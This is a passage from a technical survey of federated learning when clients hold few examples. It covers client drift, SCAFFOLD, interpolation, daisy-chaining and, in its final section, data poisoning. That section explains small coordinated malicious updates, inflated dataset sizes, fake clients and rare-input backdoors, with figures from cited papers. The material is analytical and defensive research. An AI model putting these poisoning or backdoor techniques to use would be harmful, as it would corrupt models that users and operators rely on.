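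Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, correct the direction of each local step. Every client stores a vector c_i, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average c of these vectors over all clients. A local step is then

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\big(\nabla F_i(w)-c_i+c\big).$$

At the end of a round, the client replaces c_i with the average gradient along its path, which it can compute from how far its model moved. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that the ideal correction cancels the client's gradient at w\*. In the two-client example, these gradients are 0.091 and −0.091. Once each client subtracts its own, both corrected gradients are zero at w = 0.091, so both clients move toward the true optimum.

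With S clients per round and strongly convex losses, SCAFFOLD reaches an error of ε in a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{\nu^2}{\mu KS\varepsilon}+\frac L\mu+\frac mS,$$

up to logarithms. This does not depend on how much the clients' gradients differ. The corresponding bound for FedAvg has terms that grow with G, as well as (1 + B²)L/μ in place of L/μ. In the regression example with 100 features and one example per client, 1 + B² is 102.

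Karimireddy and colleagues split EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, among 100 clients and used 20 of them per round. The table gives the number of rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50% test accuracy.

| Method | Sorted by label, 1 local pass | Sorted by label, 20 passes | Random split, 1 local pass | Random split, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch training (one step) | 317 | – | 416 | – |
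| FedAvg | 258 | over 1,000 | 83 | 4 |
| FedProx | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 459 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 77 | 266 | 60 | 4 |

Extra local passes hurt FedAvg badly when each client had only a few kinds of character, but helped it a lot when the data was split randomly. SCAFFOLD was at least as fast as FedAvg in all four cases. The results may understate how well FedProx can do, because λ was fixed at 1 and the authors note that tuning it can help. Wang and colleagues report that SCAFFOLD and FedAvg perform about equally well on many realistic federated datasets, which fits their finding that average drift is small on those datasets.

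SCAFFOLD offers little to a client that takes part once. It has no stored c_i, so it starts from zero and subtracts nothing. It computes a useful c_i by the end of the round but never returns to use it. It still adds the server's c, but this also starts at zero, and each participant changes it by only 1/m of its correction. While c is near zero, a first-time client's update is nearly the same as in FedAvg. The m/S term in the bound reflects this, since it is roughly the number of rounds needed to reach every client once. With 10 million phones and 1,000 per round, that is 10,000 rounds, about as long as phone training usually lasts. The EMNIST experiments did not test this case. Even with one client per round, SCAFFOLD ran for 790 rounds on the sorted data, so each client took part about eight times.

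A first-time client could compute its gradient at the server's model and subtract that instead. For this to work well, the server would also have to send the average gradient at the same model, which requires an extra exchange in each round. Even then, local steps would help little if clients' curvatures differ a lot. For quadratic losses with every client taking part, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the useful number of local steps is about L/δ, where δ is now the largest difference between a client's curvature and the average. *The Effectiveness of Local Updates for Decentralized Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Wu, Li and Sun, 2024) extends this result beyond quadratic losses. In the regression with one example per client, L and δ are both about 100, so only about one local step is useful.

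### What larger cohorts gain

When only S of the m clients take part in a round, the average gradient also depends on which clients the server happened to pick. Woodworth and colleagues show that this adds a third term to the error of large-batch training. For one-example clients, which have no batch noise, and a cohort much smaller than the population, the bound becomes

$$\frac{LD^2}{R}+\frac{G_*D}{\sqrt{SR}}.$$

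A larger cohort reduces only the second term. The gain therefore flattens once the two terms are about equal, at a cohort size of roughly

$$S\approx\frac{G_*^2R}{L^2D^2}.$$

Because G\*² includes σ²/n, clients with fewer examples benefit from larger cohorts. If τ² = 1 and σ² = 100 at w\*, the cohort size at which the gain flattens is about 90 times as large with 1 example per client as with 1,000.

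The experiments also show diminishing returns from adding clients to each round. In the Apple simulations with one data point per user, ten times as many users per round raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. In a second EMNIST test, Karimireddy and colleagues gave each client 10% randomly chosen data and sorted the rest by label. FedAvg needed 35 rounds to reach 45% accuracy with one client per round, 17 with five and 12 with twenty. Using twenty clients instead of one cut the number of rounds to about a third but raised the total number of client visits from 35 to 240.

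Local steps limit this gain further. Qu and colleagues proved that FedAvg's error on strongly convex losses can fall in proportion to 1/S, but when only some clients take part, this requires K to stay constant as training gets longer. Their bound also has a term of order K²Γ²/T² that does not shrink with S, because averaging over more clients reduces random variation but not drift that the clients share. In the two-example distribution, FedAvg with one example per client and 50 local steps of size 0.1 settles at 0.284 however many clients the server averages.

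## Models with more parameters than a client has examples

A model with more parameters than a client has examples can usually fit all of that client's examples exactly, including any errors in them. Some results suggest that client differences do little harm to models this large, because a single model may fit every client's data. Other results suggest that clients with very little data train models that memorise it, and that averaging these models produces a poor shared model.

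### When one model fits every client's data

Interpolation means that one model w\* fits every training example of every client exactly. Each client's gradient is then zero at w\*, so a client that starts at w\* stays there, however many local steps it takes. Client drift can still slow FedAvg, but FedAvg can converge to w\* exactly.

To interpolate, the model must fit all mn examples across the clients, so it isn't enough for d to exceed n. For linear regression, d usually has to be at least mn. Some data can't be interpolated by a model of any size. For example, if two phone users continue the same sentence with different words, no model can predict both words with certainty.

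Qin, Etesami and Uribe (2022), in *Faster Convergence of Local SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, worked out how fast FedAvg converges under interpolation when every client takes part. Let T = KR be the total number of local steps per client. If every example's loss is strongly convex, with curvature between μ and L, and the step size is 1/L, the expected squared distance to w\* is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^{T}D^2.$$

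Each local step brings a client's model closer to w\* by a fixed factor, and averaging cannot undo this. Earlier bounds improved only with the number of rounds, because their step size shrank as the number of local steps K grew. But these assumptions leave little reason to federate, because if every example's loss has a single minimum and all these minima coincide, each client could find w\* alone from one example.

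Convex losses with flat directions are more realistic for small clients. For these the rate depends on a similarity measure c between 0 and 1, the largest number for which

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(F_i(w_i)-F_i(w^*)\big)\;\ge\;c\,\big(f(\bar w)-f(w^*)\big)$$

holds for all choices of client models w_i with average w̄. If c = 1, the error after T steps is at most 2LD²/(KR), so local steps help as much as extra rounds. If c = 0, it is at most LD²/R, and the number of local steps drops out.

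Clients with few examples generally fail the condition c > 0, which Qin and colleagues describe as mild. In linear regression with fewer examples than parameters (n < d), many different models fit a client's data exactly. Two clients with different inputs can each pick a model that fits their own data exactly, such that the average of the two models fits neither dataset. The left side is then zero while the right side is positive, so c must be 0. The guarantee for small clients is therefore LD²/R, the same as for large-batch training.

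Their worst case has 4R clients, only one of which has data. In each round that client can move the average by at most a fraction 1/m of the remaining distance, so the loss after R rounds is still at least of order L/R. Qin and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it needs many clients without data and a number of clients that grows with the number of rounds. It seems more plausible for phones, where cohorts of thousands are normal. If only one person uses a rare word, the other clients' data contain almost no information about its parameters.

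For non-convex losses, the bound requires strong growth: at every model, the squared gradient on a single example, averaged over any one client's examples, is at most ρ times the squared gradient of the average loss. The bound is of order Lρ/R, and local steps again do not improve it. Strong growth implies G = 0 and B² ≤ ρ − 1, so ρ can be large when clients have few examples. In the earlier regression with 100 features and one example per client, ρ is at least 102 even without label noise.

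The experimental results look better than these bounds suggest. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They sorted the photos by class and divided them among 20 clients. For about the first 3,000 rounds, progress depended only on the number of rounds. After about 6,000 rounds, when the training loss was below 0.01, progress depended on the total number of local steps. Local steps therefore gave their full benefit only once the model had nearly memorised the training set. Each client held 2,500 photos, and the results show training loss, not accuracy on new photos.

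### Which of the perfect fits FedAvg finds

When many models fit the training data perfectly, they can still differ on new data. Zhu, Vardhan and Mazumdar (2024), in *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models*, asked which one FedAvg reaches. In linear regression, a client that trains until its loss is zero ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. Suppose d exceeds mn and training starts from zero. Then FedAvg converges to the smallest model that fits all the data, which is also where gradient descent on the pooled data ends. After R rounds the remaining distance is at most

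$$(1-\theta)^R\,\|w_c\|,$$

where w_c is the pooled solution. Zhu and colleagues define θ as the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the clients' projection matrices, which is always zero when d exceeds mn. Their argument does work with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, because the error never leaves the directions that the data covers.

This can be very slow with many small clients. Random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another when d is much larger than mn. Each client then corrects the model only in the directions of its own examples, and averaging divides that correction by m. So θ is about 1/m, and 1,000 clients need about 2,300 rounds to reduce the error tenfold. Multiplying the average update by m would make training much faster, but it would also multiply whatever a malicious client sent.

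For classification, Zhu and colleagues assume that some linear classifier gets every training example right. Gradient descent on pooled data then approaches the direction of the classifier with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Only the direction of a linear classifier affects its decisions. They prove that FedAvg approaches the same direction for any fixed K, with an error of order 1/log(KR) and a training loss of order 1/(KR). The direction converges very slowly. At this rate, halving the error reached after 10,000 steps requires a total of 100 million steps.

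Increasing the number of local steps, K, helps less than these rates suggest, because the theorem requires a step size proportional to 1/K. With a loss of e^(−w), for example, K steps of size a/K raise w by about a·e^(−w) per round. After R rounds the loss is about 1/(aR), regardless of K. If clients take larger steps and solve their local problems almost completely, Zhu and colleagues can guarantee only that FedAvg finds some classifier that is right on all the training data. They can again guarantee the widest margin if the server slightly scales down each average.

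Their simulations show that the gap between FedAvg and the pooled solution depends more on the total amount of data than on the amount per client. They gave 10 clients 50 examples each and varied the number of parameters, d. Every client always had fewer examples than parameters, yet the gap peaked near d = 500, the total number of examples, and vanished only when d was well above that. Each client also had its own independently drawn true model, so no shared model could be right for all of them, and matching the pooled solution does not guarantee good predictions.

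### Very wide networks

Very wide neural networks, those with many neurons per layer, can behave almost as if they were linear in their parameters. Each weight needs to move only a tiny distance to change the output, so the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the initial weights. This regime is known as lazy training. Averaging the parameters of two such networks gives approximately the average of their predictions, which is not true of neural networks in general.

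Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, proved that the average distance between the clients' models and their mean after a round is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{width}}}.$$

The analysis assumes smooth activation functions, bounded inputs, a step size proportional to 1/width, and a condition on the initial network that lets it fit all the training data. It does not require convexity or a bound on gradient dissimilarity. According to the analysis, FedAvg at infinite width gives exactly the same model as centralised training with the same total number of steps.

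Two details weaken this result. First, the bound on how far the whole network moves during training also shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so the clients' disagreement need not shrink relative to their progress. Second, the proof of exact equivalence ignores terms of order (ηK)², which cause client drift. In the two-client example, ignoring them turns the weights 1 − (1 − ηa)^K into ηKa, the small-step weights, which do not distort the average. The equivalence therefore holds only for small amounts of local training.

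Wider models did help in less idealised experiments. Jian and Liu divided standard image datasets among 10 clients, once at random and once with very uneven class proportions, and used an ordinary fixed step size. The table shows how much lower accuracy was with the uneven split than with the random one.

| Network and dataset | Increase in width factor | Loss at narrowest | Loss at widest |
|---|---|---|---|
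| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 44.9% | 2.4% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 44.6% | 14.8% |

If these losses had followed the square-root rate, the widest networks would have lost about 4.4%, 7.9% and 11.2%. The first two lost less than that and the third lost more, so the theorem probably explains only part of the benefit. The clients also had about 5,000 images each on average, so the experiments show that width helps with uneven classes but give little evidence about small samples. A test closer to that setting used 500 images from two classes, with each client holding about 50 images of a single class. FedAvg with 2 or 5 local steps then had nearly the same training and test loss as centralised training.

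The proofs require networks far wider than those used in practice. In *Local SGD Optimizes Overparameterized Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2022) proved that FedAvg drives the training loss of deep ReLU networks to zero. Their theorem requires a width of order m·n¹⁶·ℓ¹² for ℓ layers, leaving out several other factors. With n = 10 examples per client and ℓ = 2 layers, n¹⁶ℓ¹² is already about 4 × 10¹⁹. Networks of ordinary width also change their internal features substantially during training, which probably explains much of their accuracy, whereas in the lazy regime those features stay close to their random starting values.

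### Local overfitting and the Radon point

Kamp and colleagues were concerned that models trained on tiny datasets are often bad and that a single bad model can ruin an average. In one simulation, they trained a small neural network across 50 clients, each with 10 examples of 100 features. After each averaging step, the clients' training accuracy quickly returned to 100%. Test accuracy was 76% when the server averaged the models every 200 local steps and 80% when it averaged them after every step, compared with 88% for training on the pooled data.

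Overfitting can also expose the clients' data. *CSVAR* (2025) reports a test in which an attacker tries to tell from a trained model whether a given image was in its training set. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored near 0.5 against moderately trained models and 0.70 against heavily overfitted ones.

Kamp and colleagues replace the average with a Radon point to analyse how good local models must be. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls, the regions they enclose, overlap. A Radon point is any point in that overlap. For four points in a plane, if one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is the Radon point. Otherwise, the Radon point is where the diagonals of the quadrilateral cross.

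Suppose the loss is convex, and call a model bad if its error exceeds some target. If all models in one group are good, then every point in that group's hull is good too, including the Radon point. A bad Radon point therefore requires at least one bad model in each group. If each local model is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of two or more bad ones is at most

$$\frac{r(r-1)}{2}\,p^2.$$

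The server can repeat this by taking Radon points of Radon points. For h levels, Kamp and colleagues use the bound given earlier, (rp)^(2^h), which helps only if p is below 1/r. More data per client lowers p, so this condition sets a minimum dataset size below which aggregation brings no guaranteed improvement.

In the particle physics experiment described earlier, on a dataset called SUSY, d is 19, so r is 21. There are 441 clients, or 21², which allows two levels. The 441 models give 21 Radon points, which in turn give one. The threshold 1/r is about 4.8%. This may be too high, because the argument above gives 210p² for one level, and repeating it guarantees an improvement only when p is below 1/210, or about 0.5%. Each client has only two examples to determine 19 parameters, so p would surely exceed both thresholds for any demanding target.

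The 65% test accuracy given earlier for the Radon point alone comes from an early preprint by Kamp and colleagues. The version published at ICLR 2023 reports 64% when the server aggregates every 50 steps and 68% when it aggregates after every step. Local overfitting is unlikely to explain the low accuracy in the second case, because taking an ordinary average after every step would have been equivalent to training on pooled batches. Most of the remaining accuracy loss probably comes from the Radon point itself, which discards information that an average keeps.

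### Passing models from client to client

Kamp and colleagues' remedy, federated daisy-chaining, works as follows:

1. Every client trains a model on its own examples for one step and sends it to the server.
2. The server shuffles the models and sends each one, unchanged, to a randomly chosen client.
3. The clients train the models they have received, and the server shuffles again.
4. After b such rounds, the server averages all the models, or takes their Radon point, and sends the result to everyone.

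Each model in effect follows ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the pooled data, with one random client's dataset as the batch at each step. In the SUSY experiment, models are aggregated every 50 rounds. Between aggregations, each model trains on average on about 95 examples from about 47 different clients. Having well over 19 examples for its 19 parameters helps explain how daisy-chaining matched the 77% accuracy of training on pooled data.

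How many rounds does a model need to see enough clients? A lemma in the preprint claims that every model has seen at least k different datasets with probability 1 − δ after

$$\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(\frac{m-1}{m}\big)\,(m-k+1)\,m}$$

rounds, if the server shuffles every round. For m = 441, k = 10 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 0.01 rounds. It cannot be right, since a model visits one client per round and needs at least ten rounds to see ten datasets. The proof computes the chance that all the models miss one fixed set of datasets. It should have bounded the chance that at least one model misses any such set.

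The ICLR version replaces the lemma with a bound based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a given number of different items. With the same numbers, the bound gives 10.2 rounds, which rounds up to 11. This is the right order of magnitude but still slightly too low. The chance that a model has reached fewer than ten different datasets after 11 random visits is about 0.56%, so about 2.5 of the 441 models would fall short on average. After 13 visits the chance is about 9 in a million per model, and all 441 models reach at least ten datasets with probability above 99%. The error does not harm the method, because 50 rounds between aggregations is more than enough.

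Kamp and colleagues used averaging for neural networks because the Radon argument requires convexity. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 150 clients, 64 images each | Brain MRI: 25 clients, 8 scans each | Chest X-rays: 150 clients, 8 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy-chaining with averaging | 62.9 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Daisy-chaining alone | 58.4 | 57.7 | 79.8 |
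| FedAvg, averaging every step | 55.8 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FedAvg, averaging every 10 steps | 48.7 | 75.6 | 79.4 |
| FedProx | 51.1 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Pooled data | 65.1 | 82.1 | 84.1 |

Daisy-chaining with averaging was the best federated method in all three tests, but its lead on the MRI scans was small. It beat FedProx by 1.9 points, which is one scan in a test set of 53. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was larger but harder to interpret. The batch size was apparently 64, a client's whole dataset, so FedAvg with averaging after every step is almost the same as training on all 9,600 images in one batch. That version of FedAvg still scored 9 points below the pooled baseline, which had separately tuned settings. Local overfitting between averages can hardly explain that gap, though it may explain the further 7 points lost by averaging every 10 steps.

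Daisy-chaining's advantage over FedAvg also depends on n, the number of examples per client. It still did better with 150 images per client, but the two methods performed equally well when the full CIFAR-10 training set was split among the clients. When each client had only two of the ten classes, daisy-chaining reached 34.2% accuracy and FedAvg at most 30.2%. Daisy-chaining seems to help much more with small samples than with real differences between clients.

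Daisy-chaining also creates security risks. Each client receives another client's model directly, rather than only an average as in FedAvg, and can probe it for that client's data. The preprint notes that the recipient doesn't know whose model it has, and suggests adding noise or encrypting each model for its next recipient. But the server can't inspect encrypted models before forwarding them. Secure aggregation can't be used instead, because the server would see only a sum and have no individual models to pass on.

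When clients pass models directly to one another, a malicious client can send a corrupted model that no averaging has diluted. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server aggregates every 50 rounds, a model passes through at least one malicious client between aggregations with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Later training on honest clients may repair some of the damage. Kamp and colleagues count the Radon point as a robust aggregation rule, but here the models being aggregated would include far more suspect ones than there are malicious clients.

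### Why the two sets of results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when d is compared with the total number of examples, mn, as well as with n. In the SUSY experiment, n = 2, d = 19 and mn = 882. Each client can fit its own two examples, but a linear classifier with 77% test accuracy almost certainly does not fit all 882. The clients therefore have no shared perfect model, and the interpolation results do not apply. The same is probably true of many systems with a large number of clients that each have little data, including the next-word model described earlier.

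On CIFAR-10, the model has millions of parameters (d) and the clients hold 9,600 examples in total (mn), so a perfect fit to the training data should exist. FedAvg came close, with 97% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was around 50%. Qin and colleagues prove only that the training loss falls, so the low test accuracy doesn't contradict their result. Zhu and colleagues identify the final model, but for linear models and after very many rounds. If clients memorise their data in every round, the averaged model can be poor for a long time before it reaches that final model.

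The amount of local training between averages also matters. Jian and Liu took 5 local steps per round in their main experiments, whereas the worst result in Kamp and colleagues' simulation came from 200. The Apple simulations, with one example per user, diverged when users trained for more than three passes. For small clients it seems safest to average often, unless noise added for privacy is a reason to limit the number of rounds. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) reports experiments with such noise in which FedAvg was among the best methods when clients had few examples. On MNIST, a method with one step per round caught up only when each client had a few hundred examples. This may be because FedAvg needs fewer rounds, and every round uses up some of the privacy budget.

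In the same experiments, every method became less accurate as a fixed total amount of data, mn, was split among more clients.

### Training only a few parameters

Another option is to reduce d. Developers can take a large model already trained on public data, freeze almost all of it, and let clients train only a small part. That part may be the last layer, small added modules called adapters, or a prompt, which here means a few learned vectors placed in front of the model's text input.

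*FedSSMCoOp* (Das, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt to classify medical images when each site has only a few labelled examples. The encoders that turn images and words into vectors stay frozen. In each round, the server sends out the prompt, every client adjusts it on its own images, and the server averages the changes. A prompt of four vectors with 512 numbers each would have 2,048 parameters.

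Fewer parameters mean less sampling noise relative to the signal. In the regression with standard normal features, B² was (d + 1)/n. With 16 examples per client, that is about 128 for a model with 2,048 parameters and about 690,000 for a ResNet18, which has 11 million. Real gradients are not spread evenly over all directions, so the difference between the two models is probably smaller in practice, but the smaller model should still have less relative noise.

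Another advantage of training only the last layer is that the model's output, before the final conversion to probabilities, is exactly linear in the trained parameters. Very wide networks achieve this only approximately. Zhu and colleagues tested last-layer training on a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. They divided CIFAR-10 among 10 clients so that half of each client's images came from a single class. After 60 rounds of 60 local steps each, FedAvg reached nearly the same accuracy as 3,600 steps of centralised training.

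A client can still overfit when the shared part of its model is small. In Das and colleagues' system, each client also trains a projection and a module that combines image and text features, using only its own few images, and never shares either. The shared prompt is an average of prompts that clients trained alongside different local modules, so it may suit a new client less well. All such methods also depend on the frozen model. If its features do not distinguish two diseases, a handful of trainable vectors may not compensate.

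## How exposed training with many small clients is to poisoning

Exposure here means the harm an attacker can do with a given number of clients, examples or identities. How exposure depends on n, the number of examples per client, varies with which of these is counted. If all clients together hold a million examples, an attacker who takes over one client controls 0.1% of the data when each client has 1,000 examples, but only 0.0001% when each has one. Training is therefore less exposed per compromised client when n is small. But an attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the clients, say 10%, can usually do more harm when n is small, because updates from honest clients vary more.

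Attackers can compromise the devices of real participants or, as *CARVY-FL* (2026) notes, add fake clients of their own.

### Harmful updates within the normal range

If each client has n examples and the gradient of a single example has variance σ², sampling noise alone puts a typical honest client's gradient σ/√n away from the average. For σ² = 100, that distance is 10 when clients have one example each and 1 when they have 100. A server that rejects unusual updates has to accept at least this much variation, or it will reject honest clients.

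Early defences assumed that an attacker has to change some parameters a lot. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to many parameters are enough if the malicious clients all push in the same direction. They measured these changes in standard deviations of the honest values. If a malicious update differs from the honest average by z standard deviations in every parameter, its total distance from that average is

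$$\frac{z\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

For the same z, an attacker can therefore push ten times as far at n = 1 as at n = 100.

Such an update can even look more typical than an honest one. Honest errors point in random directions, so two honest updates are about √2·σ/√n apart. The malicious update is about √(1 + z²)·σ/√n from each of them, which is smaller when z is below 1. A defence that selects the update with the closest neighbours may then pick the malicious one.

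If a fraction α of the clients sends this update, the plain average moves by αzσ/√n. With α = 10% and z = 1, the shift is 1 at n = 1 and 0.1 at n = 100. Late in training, when the true average gradient is small, a shift of this size can determine which way the model moves. Lower bounds prove that no aggregation rule can remove such shifts entirely.

In experiments by Baruch and colleagues, attackers who controlled 20% of the participants could halve the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model, or plant a backdoor without hurting accuracy. They didn't need to see honest clients' data, because they could estimate the normal range of updates from their own clients. This estimate assumes that all clients' data comes from one distribution. Real differences between clients widen the normal range but also make it harder for the attacker to estimate. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux,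 Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) still counts the attack among the representative threats.

Knowing how much data each client has would help the server somewhat in detecting malicious clients. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) points out that an update far from the others is strong evidence of malice if the client has many examples, but not if it has few. But the server usually has to rely on the client to report this number honestly.

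### False dataset sizes

FedAvg weights each client by the number of examples it reports. Suppose 999 honest clients hold 5 examples each, 4,995 in all, and one malicious client reports 5,000. It then receives

$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+4{,}995}\approx 50\%$$

of the weight, instead of the 0.1% it would get for reporting 5. If the honest clients held 500 examples each, the attacker would have to report about half a million to get the same share. Small honest datasets thus make a modest lie very effective. The lie may not even look suspicious, since a few real clients do hold thousands of examples. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that servers have no effective way to check, because the data is private.

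In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) tested what happens when clients overstate how many examples they hold. In one test a single client claimed 10 million examples, and in another 10% of the clients claimed a million each. Accuracy fell quickly, even when the server replaced the average with a weighted median or trimmed mean, which are designed to limit the influence of extreme values. These rules tolerate malicious clients only while they hold a minority of the total weight, and the false counts had given them most of it.

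They propose capping the reported sizes. The server picks the largest cap U at which the largest fraction α of clients hold no more than a chosen share of the total weight. With α = 10% and a limit of one half, the cap in the example above is 4,005, which still leaves the lone attacker with 44.5% of the weight. If 100 of the 1,000 clients made inflated claims, the cap would fall to 45. This cap keeps the malicious weight within what a weighted median can tolerate, but it doesn't protect a plain average, which needs a much stricter limit.

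Strict caps reduce accuracy when honest sizes differ, because they discard information about which updates are reliable. In the earlier population where half the clients have 1 example and half have 99, giving every client equal weight makes the sampling noise in the average about 25 times as large as weighting by size does. With a cap of 10, the noise is only 1.7 times as large. Portnoy and colleagues likewise found that ignoring sizes reduced accuracy, especially with the median, while their cap did about as well as full weighting when nobody attacked. If every client has about the same small number of examples, the server can ignore reported sizes with little loss of accuracy.

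The server could instead require clients that report more data to stay closer to the average. This helps, but a client can still gain influence by exaggerating how much data it has. If it claims 100 examples instead of 1, it gets 100 times the weight, while the range expected of an honest update shrinks only to a tenth, so its possible influence is still ten times as large.

### Fake identities

An attacker who runs many fake clients, often called sybils, does not need to report false sizes. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), systems that let participants freely join and leave are inherently open to this attack. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. They then added fake clients whose images of 1s were labeled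 7.

| Fake clients | 1s classified correctly | 1s classified as 7 | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Two fake clients were enough because only one honest client had any 1s. The other nine honest clients offered little protection.

Where people normally contribute very little, a fake client is easy to make. An account with two tweets looks like an ordinary Twitter user, whereas a fake hospital would need a plausible collection of scans. But when clients are small, the attacker needs more fakes to reach the same share of clients. Making up 10% of all clients takes one fake for every nine honest clients. If honest clients hold a million examples in total, that is about 111 fakes at 1,000 examples per client and about 111,000 at one example per client. The total number of fake examples is the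 same in both cases. Small clients therefore make the attack harder if each identity costs something, such as a verified phone, and make little difference if identities are free.

Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) reproduced its advantage over FedAvg on CIFAR-10. The method suits small clients less well. It uses each client's past updates, and a phone may take part only once. Two honest people who each contribute one example of the same common word send identical gradients, so they look like colluding attackers. Secure aggregation would also hide the individual updates that FoolsGold compares.

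### Cohorts with too many malicious clients

Even if the fraction of malicious clients in the population is fixed, it varies from round to round. When the server picks S clients at random from a very large population, the probability that exactly k are malicious is

$$\binom Sk\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{S-k}.$$

If 10% of clients are malicious (α = 10%) and each round samples 20 clients (S = 20), the average cohort has two malicious clients. More than four appear in about 4.3% of rounds, and ten or more in about 7 rounds per million. Over 10,000 rounds, there is about a 7% chance that at least one cohort is half or more malicious. For smaller populations, the exact formula is the hypergeometric distribution, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses.

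Small clients can reduce this risk if the server samples more of them per round. Suppose each round requires 1,000 examples. With 50 examples per client, the server needs 20 clients, and more than a fifth of them are malicious in 4.3% of rounds. With one example per client, it needs 1,000 clients, and the chance that more than a fifth are malicious is below 10⁻¹⁹.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large cohorts must be for robust aggregation. Let b be the number of malicious updates that the aggregation rule can tolerate in one round, which must be less than S/2. The number of malicious clients stays within b in all R rounds, except with probability q, if

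$$S\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(R/q)}{D(b/S,\ \alpha)},\qquad D(x,y)=x\ln\frac xy+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

D measures how far the tolerated fraction b/S is from the expected fraction α. If the two are close, a small cohort can easily exceed the limit by chance.

With α = 10%, 500 rounds and q = 1%, their formula for the smallest safe cohort gives 26 clients. For their experiment of this size, Allouah and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 11 malicious updates, although the average cohort had only 2.6. This caution has a price, because the error that remains after many rounds is of order

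$$\frac bS\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\tau^2\right),$$

where K is the number of local steps. Here b/S is 42%, about four times α. Larger cohorts allow a smaller ratio, but with diminishing returns. At 369 clients, the condition holds with b/S at 18%, and from there on the error is already of the best possible order.

Another experiment used handwritten characters from FEMNIST and 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Training failed with fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57, about twice as many as this experiment needed.

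According to the error formula, increasing the number of local steps, K, reduces the damage, because each honest update averages over more gradients and so varies less. In the experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. But the proof assumes that every local step uses a fresh example from the client's distribution. This is roughly true for FEMNIST writers, who have over 200 examples on average. A client with 5 examples soon starts reusing them, and its sampling noise can't fall below σ²/5 however many steps it takes. With σ² = 100 and τ² = 1, the formula gives 3.9 for the bracket at K = 35, but the true value for a client with 5 examples is at least 21. With one example per client, extra local steps don't reduce the sampling noise at all.

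### Overall accuracy and rare inputs

When an attacker wants to make the model worse in general, the harm depends on what share of the training data is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose approximately as a power of the corrupted share. Adding honest data lowers this share and so reduces the harm.

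A backdoor, by contrast, barely changes overall accuracy if its trigger is rare. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) shows that the extra error an ideal backdoor causes on clean data is at most the probability that a clean example contains the trigger and doesn't belong to the attacker's chosen class. A trigger that occurs in one of 100,000 inputs can therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points.

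Rare inputs are also easier to poison because few honest examples counteract the mislabelled ones. Suppose an input makes up one in 100,000 honest examples and a cohort has 1,000 clients with 5 examples each. The honest clients hold an average of 0.05 examples of it per round, and in about 95% of rounds they have none. One malicious client with five mislabelled copies has 100 times the honest clients' average, although it is only 0.1% of the cohort.

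The ratio would be the same with 500 examples per client, if the attacker also filled its dataset with mislabelled copies. But an honest client with the rare input would be easier to distinguish from the attacker, because one example in 500 has little effect on the client's update. If the rare input is the client's only example, it determines the whole update, so a filter that removes the attacker will probably remove this client too.

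In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested backdoors on rare but natural inputs, such as photos of Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker wants the model to classify as trucks. The attacks could succeed when 0.5–1% of all users were malicious, and some involved altering only the training data. Defensive filters also excluded honest users with unusual data, which is unfair to people whose inputs the model already handles worst.

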